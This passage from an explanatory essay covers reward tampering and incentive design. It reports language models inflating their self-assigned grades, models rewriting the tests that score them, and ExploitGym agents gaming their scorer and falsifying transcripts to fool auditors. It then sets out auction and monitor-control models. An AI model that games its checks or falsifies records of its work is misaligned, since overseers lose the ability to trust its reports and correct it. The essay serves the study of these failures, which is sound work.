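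The objection matters less when tampering is easy to discover. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) considers a model that answers a question, grades its own answer from 0 to 1, and receives the grade as its reward. A grade of 1 always gives the highest reward, even for a nonsense answer. A planner would work this out, and a model that only repeats what was rewarded before would soon learn to give itself high grades by trial and error. The models in the experiments did inflate their grades.

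Højmark and colleagues tested more directly whether a model acts on what it believes its grader wants. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while the model's developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If $f$ is the style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developer, the measure is

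$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

For example, if the first copy uses the style 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that only followed habits would behave the same way in both copies, so the gap would be zero.

They applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap grew during training. When the documents instead described whether graders reward honesty or finishing the task at any cost, the late version's honesty depended much more on those beliefs than the early version's. As a check, they also measured a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

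This is good evidence that some training makes models sensitive to their graders, but it doesn't show that they want reward for its own sake. For instance, a model might seek approval to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several nearby motives are at least as plausible as wanting reward. These motives are also hard to tell apart by asking the model. One model described in *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* responded to almost any question on the subject by reasoning at length about what its questioners wanted it to think.

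The ExploitGym agents' behavior was mixed too. They put enormous effort into getting a passing score, but some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances and help only the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused unless it thought it could no longer pass, which is what agents recruiting volunteers told poisoned agents. But METR also found a general inclination to help other agents, which a diagram with one agent and one reward wouldn't predict.

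An incentive diagram is therefore more useful for identifying what training might reinforce than for predicting what a particular model will do, because it shows that tampering can be rewarded but not whether the model will find out how to do it. Wu and Tang's models tampered reliably once they had found a method that worked and honest work earned little reward.

### Which assumptions of the formal remedies hold

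The current-reward-function objective requires an agent that predicts the results of its plans and scores them with a reward function it already has. Wu and Tang's training had no such step. It reinforced any response that passed the tests, including responses that had rewritten the tests. The ExploitGym agents didn't know their scoring function, and much of the harm they did came from trying to learn it. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee for agents that learn the intended reward function also permits harmful ways of gathering information, but those agents would at least be trying to learn what the designer wanted, while the ExploitGym agents were trying to learn what would pass the scorer.

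Preference training doesn't meet the conditions for an uninfluenceable process if the model writes the responses that people compare. Using responses from elsewhere would protect the reward model, but Hahm and colleagues found that, even with independent reward models, the bias can still spread when the biased responses are also better.

Decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount, but a response that rewrites its own tests raises only its own score. Even a cheat that made every submission pass would violate the assumption, because it would raise failing scores by 1 and leave passing scores unchanged.

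MONA could have helped with the copied software library, where the agent first gained access to the original and only later received its reward. An overseer who recognized the first step as a break-in could have refused to approve it. But the overseer would have to judge every step of very long runs. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as when Wu and Tang's models rewrote the tests and submitted their solutions in one response.

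Moya and colleagues' audits don't depend on the model's goals, but they need accurate information about which responses are correct. An auditor of an agent that works for days would probably have to rely on a transcript. The ExploitGym agents expected such an auditor, so they learned to falsify their transcripts.

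## One cheating problem written in both kinds of model

An owner hires an auctioneer, Carl, to sell one item in a second-price auction. The item is worth 10 to Alice and 5 to Bob, and they bid those amounts. Carl opens the envelopes alone and tells the owner who won and how high the other bid was. Alice then pays the amount Carl reported.

Suppose the owner pays Carl 10 percent of the price. He earns 0.5 if he reports Bob's bid truthfully and 0.9 if he reports it as 9. The owner can remove Carl's reason to exaggerate by paying him a flat fee of 0.5 instead. But Alice can then offer Carl 3 to report Bob's bid as 0. She saves 5 on the item, so both of them gain at the owner's expense.

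| Carl's pay | Bid he reports for Bob | Carl gets | Alice gains | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% commission | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10% commission | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Flat fee of 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Flat fee of 0.5, plus a bribe of 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 7 | −0.5 |

The flat fee doesn't cause the bribery. If Carl receives a share $s$ of the price, reporting 9 instead of 5 earns him an extra $4s$, so exaggerating is profitable unless $s$ is 0. Reporting 0 instead of 5 costs him $5s$ but saves Alice 5, so together they gain $5(1-s)$, and bribery is profitable unless $s$ is 1. No commission therefore removes both incentives.

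### Carl as a player and Carl as a decision node

In a game model, Carl becomes a third player. He chooses which number to report and whether to accept a bribe, and Alice can now offer him one. Hurwicz's true game includes all of these actions, and the textbook auction is the same game without them. Under the flat fee, any bribe between 0 and 5 leaves both Alice and Carl better off, so a bribe of 3 is one of many possible bargains.

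A causal influence diagram can describe the same situation with Carl as the only agent. His report is a square, with dotted arrows from the two bids because he sees them before reporting. Under the commission, solid arrows run from his report to the price, from the price to the owner's revenue, and from the revenue to his pay, which is a diamond. By Everitt and colleagues' path rule, Carl can therefore have an incentive to influence the price. Under the flat fee, there is no arrow from revenue to pay, so this path is broken. If Alice can bribe him, another path runs from his report through the price, Alice's savings, and the bribe to his income.

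Alice is only a chance node in this diagram, so the modeler has to supply the probability that she pays 3 for a report of 0. In a game, her behavior follows from her interests. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) shows how to turn the first kind of model into the second in an example about deterrence, where an adversary first modeled as part of the environment becomes a second agent with a decision and a utility.

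The parts of the two models match as follows:

| In Carl's auction | In the game | In the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Carl can't influence the price | He has no action such as "report 9" | No arrow runs from his decision to the price |
| Carl sees the bids before he reports | His strategy can depend on them | Dotted arrows run from the bids to his decision |
| Carl earns a commission | His payoff rises with the price | An arrow runs from revenue to his pay |
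| Nobody can check his report | He has a deviation that nobody can observe | An unmonitored path runs from his report to his pay |

A modeler who forgets about bribery will leave out an action in the game or an arrow in the diagram. Nothing in either model reveals the omission, so the modeler would wrongly conclude that the flat fee solves the problem.

The match in the last row is only approximate. Alice observes a price of 9, but she can't compare it with Bob's bid. The path is unmonitored because no arrow runs from Bob's bid to anyone who could object. But arrows can't show which lies are safe. They are the same whether the auctioneer charges Alice 10, which is a safe deviation, or 11, which is not.

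Honest bidding in a second-price auction also depends on there being no arrow from a bidder's own bid to her price. Garrido-Merchán compares this to a reward term that an agent can't game because the agent's action isn't an input to it. Carl adds that arrow when he reads Alice's bid and sets her price just below it.

### Changing payments or changing preferences

Garrido-Merchán also matches terms from the two fields. A mechanism corresponds to a reward function together with the rules of the environment, a payment to an added reward term, and incentive compatibility to the condition that an agent gains nothing by reward hacking.

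The fields differ most in what the designer can change. Economists who design mechanisms take people's preferences as given, as Hurwicz did, so the owner can decide how to pay Carl but can't stop him from wanting money.

If a program did Carl's job, its designer could also try to choose its objective. For example, she could score its report $r$ by $-(r-b)^2$, where $b$ is Bob's bid. Alice could still send money to an account the program controls, but the money wouldn't improve its score. Falsifying the record of Bob's bid might benefit Alice, but it wouldn't improve the program's score either, because an honest report already gets the highest possible score. The current-reward-function objective is similar, because the agent can still rewrite its reward function but would gain nothing by doing so.

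This works only if the finished program has the objective its designer chose. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, don't assume this. Their designer doesn't know an AI agent's preferences or abilities, and can only add rewards to the preferences it already has. She is in much the same position as Carl's employer, except that rewards for a program can be free and unlimited, in which case the very large payments in Rahman's contract would not be an obstacle.

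In one of their examples, a weak AI monitor supervises a stronger AI, the actor. The right action is to match a number between 0 and 1 that only the actor can see. The actor prefers to overshoot it by some amount, which the monitor knows, but the monitor also prefers to overshoot slightly. The human's loss is the average squared error. If the monitor prefers to overshoot by 0.1, their formulas give these losses:

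| What the monitor controls | Loss if the actor is unbiased | Loss if the actor prefers to overshoot by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the actor may act at all | 0 | 0.090 |
| Which actions the actor may take | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The actor's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that controls the rewards makes the actor share its bias, so the loss is always $0.1^2$. Giving the monitor this much power is worthwhile if the actor has the larger bias more than about 12 percent of the time. Below about 9 percent, the human does better if the monitor can only approve or block the actor.

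Bergemann and colleagues then remove the monitor's influence by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, each of which exactly cancels one possible bias. Each schedule also offers a bonus for two absurd actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, which attract the actor only if the monitor has picked the wrong schedule. Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3 and the monitor picks the schedule for 0.2, hoping to leave an overshoot of 0.1. The actor then chooses 1.8 whenever the right answer is above 0.9, and the monitor's loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.056. The monitor therefore does best to choose the correct schedule. The human needs to know only an upper limit on the actor's bias. The model still assumes that the human commits to the menu and that the actor receives the chosen rewards unaltered.

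### Games that include their own rules

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) combines the two formalisms in causal games, which are diagrams with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Every variable also has an extra parent that holds the rule for setting it. In Carl's auction, one of these rule variables holds the formula for his pay, another holds the formula for the price, and others hold the strategies of Carl, Alice and Bob.

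Arrows between rule variables show what each agent takes into account when choosing a strategy. Carl's strategy depends on how the owner pays him, and Alice's depends on his strategy. Alice learns nothing more from Carl's pay once she knows how he will report, so her strategy needs no direct arrow from it.

This lets Hammond and colleagues distinguish a rule change that agents know about when they choose their strategies from one that takes effect after they have chosen. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to changes that only some agents can see.

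The difference matters when the owner replaces Carl's flat fee with a commission. Suppose Carl reported honestly under the flat fee, bidders' values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and there is no reserve price. Once Carl responds to the commission, he raises the price to the winning bid. A bidder who expects this does best to bid half his value.

| Who responds to the commission | Alice's bid | Bob's bid | Price | Average price over all values |
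|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Carl | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Carl and Alice | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.42 |
| Everyone | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.33 |

Carl's cheating doubles the average price if the bidders don't expect it, but has no effect on the average if they do. Garrido-Merchán does the same calculation for honest first-price and second-price auctions, where the average price is also a third of the highest possible value. When only Carl and Alice know about the commission, Bob may win the item in a tie although Alice values it twice as much.

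Causal games also allow for more than one equilibrium. Under the flat fee and without bribes, Carl earns the same whatever he reports. A single-agent diagram correctly shows that he has no incentive to lie, but he has no incentive to tell the truth either. Hammond and colleagues therefore let an agent's decision process return several acceptable strategies, and they answer a question by giving the results for every equilibrium. Under the flat fee, Carl is honest in only some equilibria.

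Their main application is a rule that Britain's financial regulator proposed for home insurance. Insurers were attracting new customers with low prices and then charging them more to renew. In a model with two insurers, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers £244. Banning the difference leads one insurer to charge all its customers £288 and the other £250, because exploiting customers who never switch is more profitable than winning new ones. The average customer's gain falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also makes switching free, both insurers charge £224 and the gain rises to £72. Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified, but it shows why a regulator can't predict the effect of a new rule by assuming that everyone's strategies stay the same.

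A standard game tree shows the order of moves but not which strategies depend on which rules. A single-agent diagram shows dependencies but leaves out other agents who adapt when a rule changes. A causal game shows the dependencies and includes those agents, although a tree is often clearer when some choices end the game early and others lead to many more moves.

Hammond and colleagues left auction design and incentive tests for several agents to future work. The single-agent tests don't automatically apply to several agents. For example, extra information never hurts a lone decision-maker, but it can hurt a player whose rivals know she has it.

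### Law as one stable arrangement among many

These models of Carl's auction still leave the owner outside the game, because they assume that she pays him what she promised. A court could make her pay, but then the judge is another player who needs a reason to apply the law. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, considers what happens when every enforcer is inside the game. He compares law to chess, where the rules don't physically prevent a player from grabbing the other's king, but doing so would damage the player's reputation in the larger game of life.

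Let $C_i$ be player $i$'s legal strategies and $D_i$ all the strategies she could feasibly use. Myerson calls the legal game enforceable if, for every player $i$, every combination $c_{-i}$ of legal strategies by the others and every illegal strategy $d_i$, she has some legal strategy $c_i$ with

$$U_i(c_i, c_{-i}) > U_i(d_i, c_{-i}).$$

This is a precise version of the weaker of the two enforcement tests described earlier, which requires obeying to be better only when the others obey. Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull introduced sets of strategies with this property in 1991 and named them curb sets, short for "closed under rational behavior".

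The same true game can contain many such sets. Suppose two judges each choose between a rulebook that makes winners pay the second-highest bid and one that makes them pay their own bid. A judge who contradicts the other loses her job. Either rulebook is then enforceable, and the payoffs don't determine which one the judges use. Myerson argues that culture and tradition settle such questions by making one arrangement the obvious one to expect. A rival constitution has no force as long as everyone expects officials to punish those who follow it.

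Basu's account of law rests on similar reasoning. It treats police and judges as players too, so a new statute changes behavior by changing what people expect one another to do, not what they can physically do.

The remaining guarantee is that each person does best to obey as long as everyone else does. This doesn't protect the law if many people change their expectations at once.

Officials also need enough to lose. If Carl can take a bribe of 3 and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, his job must be worth at least 12 to him. But a ruler who promises officials such large rewards can gain by convicting them falsely and selling their posts to others. In Myerson's solution, high officials witness one another's trials. If the ruler cheats one of them, the rest stop trusting the ruler and start abusing their own power. He assumes that a ruling group without mutual trust would soon lose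 power to its rivals, so enforcement still depends partly on competition from outside the group.

### Agents that are part of their own environment

Game theory and influence diagrams both assume that an agent can set its decision freely while the rest of the world stays fixed. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant drop this assumption. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a controller and a screen, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she tries to affect. Emmy has no fixed inputs and outputs, she is smaller than her world, and her decisions are facts about that world like any others.

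Even an easy choice can then go wrong. Suppose a program with access to its own code can take either 5 or 10 dollars. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get $x$, and if I take 10, I get $y$". If it finds a proof in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

Suppose the program found a proof of the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". It would then take 5. The first half of the statement would be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. So a proof exists, and if the program searches long enough, it finds it and takes the smaller amount. Its reasoning is valid, but doesn't show what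 would have happened if it had taken 10.

Guarantees about learning can also fail. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans for the best expected reward. Under some assumptions it performs well in all of them, but AIXI itself isn't computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the first AIXI agent therefore doesn't consider any environment containing a second one, so guarantees that assume an agent considers its actual environment don't apply there.

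Ordinary programs face a related problem when they predict each other. If Alice's bidding program runs a copy of Carl's to predict its report, and Carl's runs a copy of hers, neither finishes. Reflective oracles, a theoretical device that Demski and Garrabrant describe, avoid this by answering questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction, much as players of rock-paper-scissors choose at random. Agents can then reason consistently about one another as parts of the same world, as they do in a Nash equilibrium, but only if they have unlimited computing power.

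Ideal probabilities are supposed to protect their holder from any set of bets that is certain to lose money, but no agent can achieve this without knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs. Agents with limited computing power can still have a weaker guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical induction considers only bets that somebody could find with a limited amount of computation. Ferreira and Weinberg's auction has a similar limit, since it deters only an auctioneer who can't break the commitment scheme.
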